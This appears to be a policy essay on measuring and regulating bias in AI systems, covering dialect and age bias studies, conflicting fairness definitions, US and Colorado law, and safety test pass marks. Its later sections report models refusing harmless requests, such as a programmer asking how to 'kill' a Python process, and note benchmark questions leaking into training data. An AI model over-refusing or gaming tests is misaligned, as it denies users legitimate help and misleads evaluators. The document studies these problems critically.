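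Glickman and Sharot tracked a bias from people to a machine and then to other people. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers classified groups as sad 65% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task with the network. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. Their initial answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they started working with the network, and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they were not copying it.

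The bias did not grow when the researchers replaced the network with other people. It still grew, but less, to 55.3%, when they kept the network and told participants it was a person. So the network's answers were more biased than a person's, and participants also gave them more weight because they came from a machine.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 100 people, who repeatedly chose which of six faces, differing in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then saw Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, while a control group saw abstract patterns. Both groups then chose again. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the first group and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the control group, so the pictures had an effect of about 7 percentage points. Participants chose again straight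 after seeing the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

People are also bad at noticing this influence. In another of the experiments, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from an accurate, a biased or an erratic program. The accurate program cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, which shows that good systems can improve judgement. The biased program shifted their answers by a similar amount, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. A law therefore can't rely on users to report whether a system has affected them.

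### Following a biased recommendation

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well that protects against bias. They had 528 people choose three of five job candidates to interview, with four minutes for each choice. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard the choices of people who weren't paying attention. They analysed 1,526 choices across 16 occupations.

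The researchers simulated the recommendations, so they could set the bias exactly. In the moderate version, they based the rate of favouring White candidates on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The reverse version favoured the other candidates by the same amount. Participants had to choose three people, so they nearly always chose a majority from one group.

| What the system recommended | Chose mostly White candidates, high-paid jobs | Chose mostly White candidates, low-paid jobs |
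|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates more often | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Other candidates more often | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, people chose White candidates at about the same rate as the system did. When it was extreme, they resisted it only slightly. A few of the differences in the table, such as the one between 54% and 70%, could be due to chance. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them. The paper reports that taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so lawmakers shouldn't rely on such tests to reduce bias.

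The experiment probably overstates how often a careful recruiter would follow the system. The four good candidates were about equal, so participants lost nothing by following it, and a tired participant had good reason to accept its choice. Real recruiters have more at stake and usually have more information. But shortlists contain near-ties, and recruiters are often in a hurry. A law that accepts human review as a safety measure should therefore require a test of what the reviewers change. If the agency's recruiters overrule the assistant in 2 cases out of 1,000, their review adds very little.

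### Passing the familiar test

A model can give unprejudiced answers about a group and still treat its members worse. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, short texts in African American Language and in standard American English. Many of the texts were pairs with the same meaning, and none mentioned race. When asked to judge an unspecified crime from the text alone, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American Language and 62.1% of the others. For a murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the speakers of African American Language and 22.8% of the others.

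Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. The further training on human judgements had improved what models said about the group when it was named, but had no clear effect on how they treated its dialect. This may be because the second model, which predicts the raters' choices, has the same bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which such models often gave lower scores to text in African American Language.

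More recent models still show the effect. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), Törnberg tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. When he changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 were more likely to call the person hireable if the name was typical of Black Americans, by 3 percentage points on average. When he changed only the dialect, all 19 were less likely to call the person hireable, by 30 points, and 77 points less likely to call the text professional in tone.

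Anyone who ran only the name test would conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained against the best-known test of hiring bias and overcorrected, without addressing other cues. His results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, since he did not examine how any of the models was trained. The hireability result for dialect is also based on only 15 pairs of texts, which he constructed himself. Still, a gap in the same direction in every model is hard to attribute to chance. Developers have since released newer models, which a regulator would also need to test.

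Older people could face a similar problem. A résumé that leaves out the date of birth may still mention a typing certificate, an AOL address or a first name that was popular in 1950. A model might give the same score to résumés that say "aged 68" and "aged 35" but a lower score to one with an AOL address. Testers should vary these indirect clues as well as the stated age.

### Changing the result by changing the test

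The format of a test can change how much bias it finds. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning but in different dialects. They asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, first separately and then side by side. They measured bias as an effect size, which is the average difference in ratings divided by how much the differences vary from pair to pair. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size was about 52% larger when the tweets were shown side by side.

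The increase was less consistent in some other versions of Llama, and all the models were small or already dated. The result still supports testing a system the way the customer will use it. An employer who ranks applicants against each other needs a side-by-side test, because one-at-a-time scores may make the system look fairer than it will be. Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse in side-by-side ratings, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models described African Americans positively when race was explicit. The researchers asked different questions of different models, so both findings may be right, and it would be unwise to base a legal test on either alone.

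Measured bias also depends on the instructions a system is given. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), giving Claude Haiku a role to play cut the gap between dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 on a 10-point scale of bias, but the same technique failed with Llama 3.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made Llama's bias worse. A developer could therefore publish a good score obtained with an instruction that no operator uses. Testing with the operator's own instructions, and publishing them with the score, would prevent this.

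Most of these tests use requests that rarely or never arise in practice, such as sentencing a murderer on the basis of one tweet or generating 10,000 imaginary housekeepers. Artificial requests are good for detecting an association but bad for predicting how often it harms someone. Van der Linden and colleagues used a single wording throughout, which made their models comparable but leaves open what other wordings would produce. Operators can do better by drawing test requests from what their customers actually type, after removing personal details. If the agency's clients mostly ask for brochures, a good score on murder trials does not show that the brochures will be unbiased.

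Refusals can also distort a score. In Törnberg's test with names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers only 70% of the time, largely because its safety system blocked questions about negative traits. He excluded the missing answers, which is reasonable, but the score then covers only the questions the model answered. A model that refuses every question about laziness and answers every question about creativity may look unbiased simply because the questions about the negative trait are missing from its score. A report should give the refusal rate for each kind of question and for each group.

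Finally, researchers usually publish their test questions, so the next model's training data may include them, sometimes with the answers. A developer may also train on similar questions with good intentions. Either way, the score improves more than the behaviour does. The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the results. If a model shows a 2-point gap between age groups on the published questions and a 12-point gap on new ones, the published test is no longer a good measure of its bias. A regulator can keep its questions secret, but then developers and the public can't check whether the questions are fair. One compromise is to write a new set each year and publish each set after use.

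## Choosing a definition of fairness when the definitions conflict

A test can show that a system treats two age groups differently, but not whether the difference is unfair. A law against unfair treatment therefore needs a definition of fairness, and the most common definitions conflict. Suppose a bank adds a tool to its chatbot that reads customers' messages and flags likely scam victims. A false positive is a flagged customer who isn't a victim, and a false negative is a victim the tool misses. There are at least four ways to judge whether the tool is fair to customers over 65.

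### Four definitions

Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, require the tool to flag the same share of each group. This is easy to check because the bank only has to count flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the definition well suited to hiring and university admissions, where an institution may want, or the law may require, equal proportions from each group. It suits the scam tool badly because, if scammers deceive older customers twice as often as younger ones, even a perfect tool would flag older customers at twice the rate and fail the test.

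Under equal error rates, the tool wrongly flags the same share of non-victims in both groups (the false positive rate) and misses the same share of victims. This definition protects honest customers from facing extra suspicion because of their age. To check it, however, the bank has to find out who the victims were, and if it blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was a scam.

Under equal reliability, the share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in both groups. This lets the bank's staff respond to every flag in the same way. For tools that give a score instead of a flag, the equivalent is calibration. Of the older customers with a score of 30%, about 30% should be victims, and the same should hold for younger customers. Even a calibrated score can produce flags that are more reliable for one group than the other. Suppose the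 bank flags everyone who scores 60% or more. If most of the flagged older customers score 90% and most of the flagged younger ones score 60%, flags on older customers will be right more often.

A bad tool can also be calibrated. If 20% of older customers and 10% of younger customers are victims, the bank could give every older customer a score of 20% and every younger customer a score of 10%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, although they would be based only on age. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes research that connects this manipulation with redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Nobody can detect the manipulation from the scores and outcomes alone, so a regulator that relies on calibration also needs to see what information the tool uses.

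The fourth definition, equal treatment of similar individuals, compares people instead of groups. In its formal version, the difference between two people's results may not exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the people. This matches what many people mean by fairness, but somebody has to decide which differences count. For example, two customers might each send $5,000 to a new account abroad, but one of them is 80 and lives alone. The bank wanted the definition to settle whether they are similar, but it has to decide that before it can apply the definition. A related definition requires that the result would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. A rough test is to change only the age on a résumé and see whether the result changes.

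### The arithmetic of a scam flag

Equal reliability and equal error rates both sound reasonable, and a legislature might want to require both. Simple arithmetic shows why it usually can't. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who are victims, and let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of victims that the tool catches. Among N customers there are p × N victims, so the tool flags TPR × p × N of them correctly. If 80% of flags are right, there are 20 wrong flags for every 80 right ones. In general, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one, which makes TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags in all. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N customers who are not victims gives the false positive rate:

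False positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose the bank has 1,000 older customers, of whom 20% are victims, and 1,000 younger customers, of whom 10% are. The tool catches 80% of the victims in each group, and 80% of its flags in each group are correct.

| | Older customers | Younger customers |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 200 | 100 |
| Victims flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Other customers flagged | 40 | 20 |
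| Customers who are not victims | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 2.2% |

An honest older customer is more than twice as likely as an honest younger one to be wrongly flagged. The tool is at least as accurate for older people in the other two respects. It flags more of them because more of them are victims. One flag in five is wrong, so more flags mean more wrong flags, and these are spread over fewer honest customers.

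To make the false positive rates equal, the bank has to give up something else:

| Version of the tool | Victims caught (older / younger) | Flags that are right (older / younger) | False positive rate (older / younger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 5.0% / 2.2% |
| More wrong flags on younger customers | 80% / 80% | 80% / 64% | 5.0% / 5.0% |
| Fewer older victims caught | 36% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 2.2% / 2.2% |
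| More accurate for older customers | 80% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 2.2% / 2.2% |

The second version annoys 25 more honest younger customers and helps no one. The third catches only 71 of the 200 older victims instead of 160, so it equalises one error rate by making the other very unequal. The tool cannot raise the younger group's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of that group's flags correct, because it would have to catch 180% of the group's victims.

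The last version is the best because it leaves nobody worse off, but the bank needs better data or a better model to achieve it. It fails the test of equal reliability because flags are now right more often for older customers, so a law that required exactly equal reliability would forbid this improvement.

A bank would usually change the score at which the tool flags someone. With a higher cut-off for older customers, the tool would typically miss more victims in that group and its remaining flags would be more reliable, so the bank would give up some equality between age groups in both respects. Two customers with the same score, one aged 45 and one aged 75, could also be treated differently, which anyone who considers them similar individuals would call unfair.

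Equal selection rates would cause errors even with a perfectly accurate tool. If the bank flagged 150 customers in each group, it would miss at least 50 of the 200 older victims and wrongly flag at least 50 younger customers, because there are only 100 younger victims.

These conflicts are sometimes small. If the base rates were 11% and 10%, the original tool's false positive rates would be about 2.5% and 2.2%, a difference most people would accept. If the base rates stayed at 20% and 10% but 95% of flags were right, the false positive rates would be 1.1% and 0.5%. Older customers would still be more than twice as likely to get a wrong flag, but wrong flags would be rare for everyone. The base rates may also be inaccurate. Banks learn of many scams only when customers report them, and if older victims are more ashamed to report, the older group's true base rate is higher than the recorded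 one.

### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova published the identity in a slightly different form to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were correct.

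In those data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. If the label were equally reliable for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders in each, then by the identity the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova showed that moving the cut-off for a high-risk label, which the two sides had argued over, would not eliminate the gap.

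If the base rates differ and some flags are wrong, her result shows that a tool that correctly flags at least one person cannot have equal reliability, false positive rates and false negative rates across both groups at once. Missed cases alone do not create the conflict. A scam tool that never flagged an honest customer would have a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and it could miss 20% of the victims in each.

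Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for the true cases, and the same average score in both groups for everyone else. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so going back to human judgement, such as a committee of bank employees estimating risk by hand, would not avoid the problem.

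These proofs still allow a tool to satisfy either equal reliability or equal error rates, and to become more accurate for everybody. But no imperfect tool can comply with a law that requires both kinds of equality for groups with different base rates. A law that requires only that tools be "unbiased" has a different fault, because almost any tool will break it under one definition and obey it under another.

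### General-purpose systems

A scam-detection tool answers one question, and the answer is either right or wrong, whereas chatbots do tasks as varied as writing love letters, summarising medical records and explaining how to roast coffee. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) give four arguments that large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, cannot be generally fair even under a single demanding definition.

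The oldest way to make a decision fair is to hide the person's group from whoever makes it. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, although the result may still be unequal. When married couples complained in 2019 that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, the card's manager, said it did not base decisions on gender. Hiding a person's group is harder in ordinary text, which has no such column. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil. Even if a developer deleted every explicit mention of a group, a model could often predict a writer's age, gender and location from the writing itself.

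Researchers who study search engines ask whether content producers get a fair share of visitors. This definition of fairness still makes sense when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, because the user will probably visit one. But if the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot can take the answer from several websites and send visitors to none of them. This satisfies the definition because every website gets an equal share, but the owners would be unlikely to consider this fair.

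The information a model should use also depends on the task. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor asking about a drug may need to know whether the patient is pregnant. Similarly, the staffing agency's assistant should usually ignore age when scoring a résumé, but a chatbot answering a question about ibuprofen should take it into account. Removing information about age from the model would help with the résumé but make the medical answer more dangerous. Anthis and colleagues also cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population it might be used with. Developers of a tool for one county's courts can at least test it on that county's defendants, but developers of a chatbot have no fixed population to test it on.

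Finally, a system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair when tested alone. Suppose an employer has 100 older and 100 younger applicants and uses two filters, one for experience and one for low salary expectations. Tested separately, each filter passes 50 people from each group. Among younger applicants the two traits are unrelated, so 25 pass both filters. Among older applicants, the experienced ones mostly expect high salaries, so only 10 pass both. Each filter's supplier could show equal pass rates for the two groups, but the employer would still interview two and a half times as many younger people. Many products combine models in this way. For example, one model may rewrite a user's request before another draws the picture.

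Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop these arguments mathematically, and that a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions. They also accept that someone may invent a definition of fairness for general-purpose systems, and that nobody yet knows how close current systems can come to satisfying the existing definitions. Of their four arguments, the one about conflicting uses is the most convincing, because a lender and a doctor would need to treat sex differently however much data they had. The argument about hiding a person's group is weaker because it rules out only one method of achieving fairness, and a model that can recognise someone's age may still treat older and younger people equally.

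Anthis and colleagues recommend the usual response, which is to pursue fairness one use at a time. Nobody can certify that an assistant is fair in general, but the staffing agency can check whether it scores equally qualified applicants equally, and can check its brochures separately using a different definition. These checks require someone who knows how people use the system, often the operator rather than the developer. Anthis and colleagues therefore want companies to share information about real requests and answers with outside researchers. They also suggest using one model to apply the right definition to another model's answers in each situation, though they warn that the checking model could repeat its own blind spots.

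### Gemini's historical pictures

It is unclear what counts as an error in a generated picture. An invented financial manager has no true race or age, so a false positive rate cannot be computed. That leaves some version of equal selection rates, in which the system shows groups equally often or in line with a baseline such as the workforce.

In February 2024, users discovered that Google's Gemini varied the race and sex of people in pictures even when a request specified a historical setting. The pictures included soldiers and political figures from periods when, as Anthis and colleagues point out, almost all of them were men of European descent. Varying the people makes sense when a user requests "a nurse", because real nurses vary and a model might otherwise show the same kind of person every time. Doing the same for America's Founding Fathers misrepresents the past. Varying age in the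 same way would put 25-year-olds among the residents of a nursing home.

The episode shows how a correction for one use can cause errors in another, but it doesn't show that correcting bias always makes a system less accurate. Glickman and Sharot's pictures of financial managers showed mostly White men, and varying the people in them would have made them more accurate. Outsiders also couldn't tell what had gone wrong inside Gemini. Anthis and colleagues note complaints about the lack of information on how the system made its pictures, and say it was hard to trace how a written request led to a particular image.

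### Two governments, two ideas of bias

The Gemini pictures soon affected federal policy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's order of July 23, mentions "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and blames training that put diversity before accuracy. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts and are ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

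The order applies only to what the federal government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. Suppliers can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing information such as the instructions a model receives before each conversation. But a supplier that breaks the contract and does not fix the problem may have to pay for the removal of its model.

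Truthfulness is a good standard for a request about the Founding Fathers. It helps less with a request for "a financial manager", because no single picture is the true one. The order's list of objectionable practices includes manipulating "racial or sexual representation" in a model's output, but the order does not settle whether adjusting pictures to match labour statistics counts as accuracy or manipulation. The list does not mention age, so a developer that corrected pictures of older workers would probably run less risk under the order.

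Colorado's 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination" would have required developers and operators to guard against discriminatory results in decisions such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the case as a contest between developers' free speech and rules on discrimination.

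The Justice Department (2026) then asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's central claim that developers could prevent unequal outcomes only by using race, sex and religion when they build their models.

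With the scam tool, a bank that sets separate cut-offs to equalise error rates does treat people differently because of their group, but it can narrow the same gap by collecting better data on scams against older people while keeping one cut-off for everyone. The objection is therefore stronger against a law that demands equal results than against one that demands testing and improvement. It is also weaker when the groups are defined by age, since American courts allow governments to draw distinctions by age much more readily than by race or sex.

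Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act before any court had to decide the matter. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) dates the change to May 14, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the original as never implemented and the replacement as narrower. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

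The new law contains no definition of fairness and no general duty to prevent unequal results. Operators that use such a tool must tell people so. If a decision goes against someone, the operator must explain the tool's role within 30 days. On request, it must also explain how to correct wrong personal data and offer a human review as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision and must not simply accept the tool's output. Only the attorney general can enforce these new duties, but developers and operators can still face claims under the state's existing discrimination laws, with fault divided between them.

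These rights help an individual challenge a mistake in her own case, but they don't help her detect a pattern across a group. The law would cover the agency's résumé scoring but not its brochures, because it excludes advertising. It probably wouldn't cover the bank's scam tool either, because it also excludes technology for preventing fraud. A general chatbot is outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

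The details were still changing this autumn. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this would not bind later enforcement.

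The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed extending the federal view to private companies. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would consider a company deceptive if it steered its system's output towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had told the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state rules that alter truthful output. News From The States reports that the proposal mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already replaced. Comments on the proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), closed on July 31.

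Critics reject the proposal's main assumption. National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the FTC falsely claims that any attempt to deal with bias makes a system less accurate. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the original Colorado law did not expressly require ideological bias, only protection against discrimination. The arithmetic for the scam tool shows that correcting bias sometimes reduces accuracy, but not always. Forcing the tool to flag equal shares of both groups would make it worse, while making it more accurate for older customers would improve both accuracy and fairness.

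The federal procurement order permits some judgements that users can see, and the FTC's proposal targets undisclosed ones. A state law that requires publishing the chosen definition of fairness is therefore more likely to survive than one that requires altering output without telling anyone, although it may still face the free-speech objection to forced disclosure.

### Deciding which errors matter most

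Drafters can't use a formula to choose between the definitions. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical idea rather than a statistical one. But drafters can work out how each error harms the person it affects.

In the scam example, suppose that each missed victim loses $5,000 and each wrong flag costs an honest customer $20 in time and annoyance. The version that equalised false positive rates by catching fewer older victims wrongly flagged about 22 fewer honest older customers but missed about 89 more older victims. It would save older people about $440 and cost them about $440,000. The savings would equal the losses only if each wrong flag did about $20,000 of harm. A rule for this tool should therefore give more weight to catching as many victims as possible in every group than to equalising false positive rates.

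The calculation is harder when the two errors hurt different people. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. The first error mainly harms victims of crime, and the second harms a defendant who may stay in jail. A single ratio can hide the fact that one person is harmed to protect another.

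Lawmakers can also reduce the harm an error does instead of how often it happens. Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a fixed penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the penalty multiplied by the difference in how often they are flagged. If the bank holds every flagged payment for three days, honest older customers wait 3.6 hours on average and honest younger ones 1.6 hours, a gap of two hours. With a one-hour hold, the gap falls to less than two minutes without any change to the tool. If a flag brings only a helpful phone call, the group with more flags may even be better off, unless its members find the calls patronising, which is a particular risk when protecting older people from scams.

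Other uses need other definitions. For medical questions, the main harm comes from wrong answers, which a pharmacist can identify, so equal error rates are suitable and practical. In hiring, the most serious error for an applicant is an unjustified rejection, but the employer can't observe how rejected people would have performed. Comparing selection rates among applicants with similar qualifications is a workable substitute, as long as the list of qualifications doesn't disadvantage older people. For pictures of workers, the law can name a baseline and exempt requests about particular people or historical events, which would avoid a repeat of the Gemini pictures.

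If the law names no definition, the company chooses one. It knows the product best, but it can pick a definition that makes the product look fair. A legislature has a better claim to decide who should bear which error because voters can remove its members, but it will struggle to foresee every use. One workable division is for the legislature to name the most serious error in a few important uses, such as hiring and lending, and for a regulator to set the fairness measure after hearing from the people affected. Colorado's attorney general must already consult consumer advocates as well as companies before making rules under the new law.

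Whoever chooses the definition, the operator should have to publish the selection rate, both error rates and the reliability of flags for each group. Otherwise the bank could truthfully advertise that its scam warnings are right 80% of the time for customers of every age, without disclosing that honest older customers get more than twice as many wrong warnings as honest younger ones.

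## Setting a pass mark when zero failures cannot be shown

Even when developers publish error rates, someone must still decide which rates are good enough. A pass mark of zero harmful answers is unworkable because no developer can reach it and no test could prove that one had. Lawmakers therefore have to accept some failures, and either set the limit themselves or name someone to set it.

### Why some harmful answers get through

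Developers can't test every message a chatbot might receive. Even with only 1,000 words, users could write 10³⁰ different ten-word messages. Developers can try only a tiny sample of these, and trying each one once can miss a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that many more questions produced a harmful answer when models were asked them repeatedly than when asked once.

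People also use these systems in ways nobody planned. The staffing agency offers its assistant for writing brochures and job advertisements, but a client might ask it whether an applicant's trembling hand is a sign of Parkinson's disease. No reasonable test of the assistant's intended uses would include that question.

The same answer can be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. A diet of 800 calories a day may suit a patient supervised by a doctor but could kill a teenager with anorexia. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal the user's intent but typically no single message does. Even a clear purpose may not help, because makers of live vaccines have to grow the same germs a terrorist would want. Computer scientists have shown that, for some models, no fast filter can reliably separate harmful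 requests from harmless ones.

### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, so a pass mark for safety alone rewards over-refusal. Stricter safety training can also increase over-refusal (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) give the example of a programmer asking Llama 2 how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2 refused on the grounds that it could not help anyone harm a living being, including a Python process.

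Anthropic measured this trade-off in September 2026 by testing its model Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the instructions it uses on its own website. The instructions raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%. Because harmless requests are far more common, the needless refusals can outnumber the harmful answers prevented. If 1,000 of every 100,000 sensitive requests are harmful, the instructions cause about 337 needless refusals and prevent about 49 harmful answers, or roughly seven refusals for each one prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 49 answers would have done.

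A developer can sometimes reduce both errors by building a better model. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. These are four of their results on one set of questions:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given a harmful answer |
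|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata had higher rates of both errors than Qwen, so its many refusals did not make it safer. A regulator can therefore demand low rates of both. However, these four models are small, and the study did not cover commercial systems such as ChatGPT.

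In commercial systems, filters may block more requests than the model refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5 was tested on a public set of harmless questions chosen to be difficult, a filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. Anthropic's own test of Opus 5, which left out some of the filters customers encounter, found refusal rates of 0.47% with its website instructions and 0.09% without them. Neither test measures the rate for ordinary users. A law that caps wrongful refusals at 5% means little unless it specifies the test questions and whether blocks by filters count.

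Developers sometimes choose a high rate of over-refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted the over-refusal in biology because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August a retrained filter cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, though Anthropic expects some mistakes to remain. Customers had complained about the interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes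 a company founder whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them.

### How many failures a test can rule out

Even a low failure rate can produce many harmful answers when a chatbot is widely used. If one conversation in 100,000 produces a harmful answer, an operator with 1,000 conversations a day can expect one about every three months. An operator with 100 million conversations a day can expect 1,000 a day. To get down to one a day, the larger operator would need a rate of one in 100 million.

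Even a rate of one in 100,000 is hard to prove. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p × n ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the true rate is probably below 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to papers from 1934 and 1983.

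By this rule, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to eight public sets of safety questions. The largest has 2,100 questions, and AdvBench, a well-known set, has 520.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 tests | Chance of no failures in 2,100 tests | Clean tests needed to rule the rate out |
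|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

These sets are good enough to detect common failures but close to useless for rare ones. A system that fails once in 100 tests would almost certainly fail at least once in AdvBench's 520, but one that fails once in 10,000 would nearly always get a perfect score.

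The rule is also hard for developers to meet. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. Allowing one failure would be less strict, but the developer would then need about 474,000 tests to support the same conclusion.

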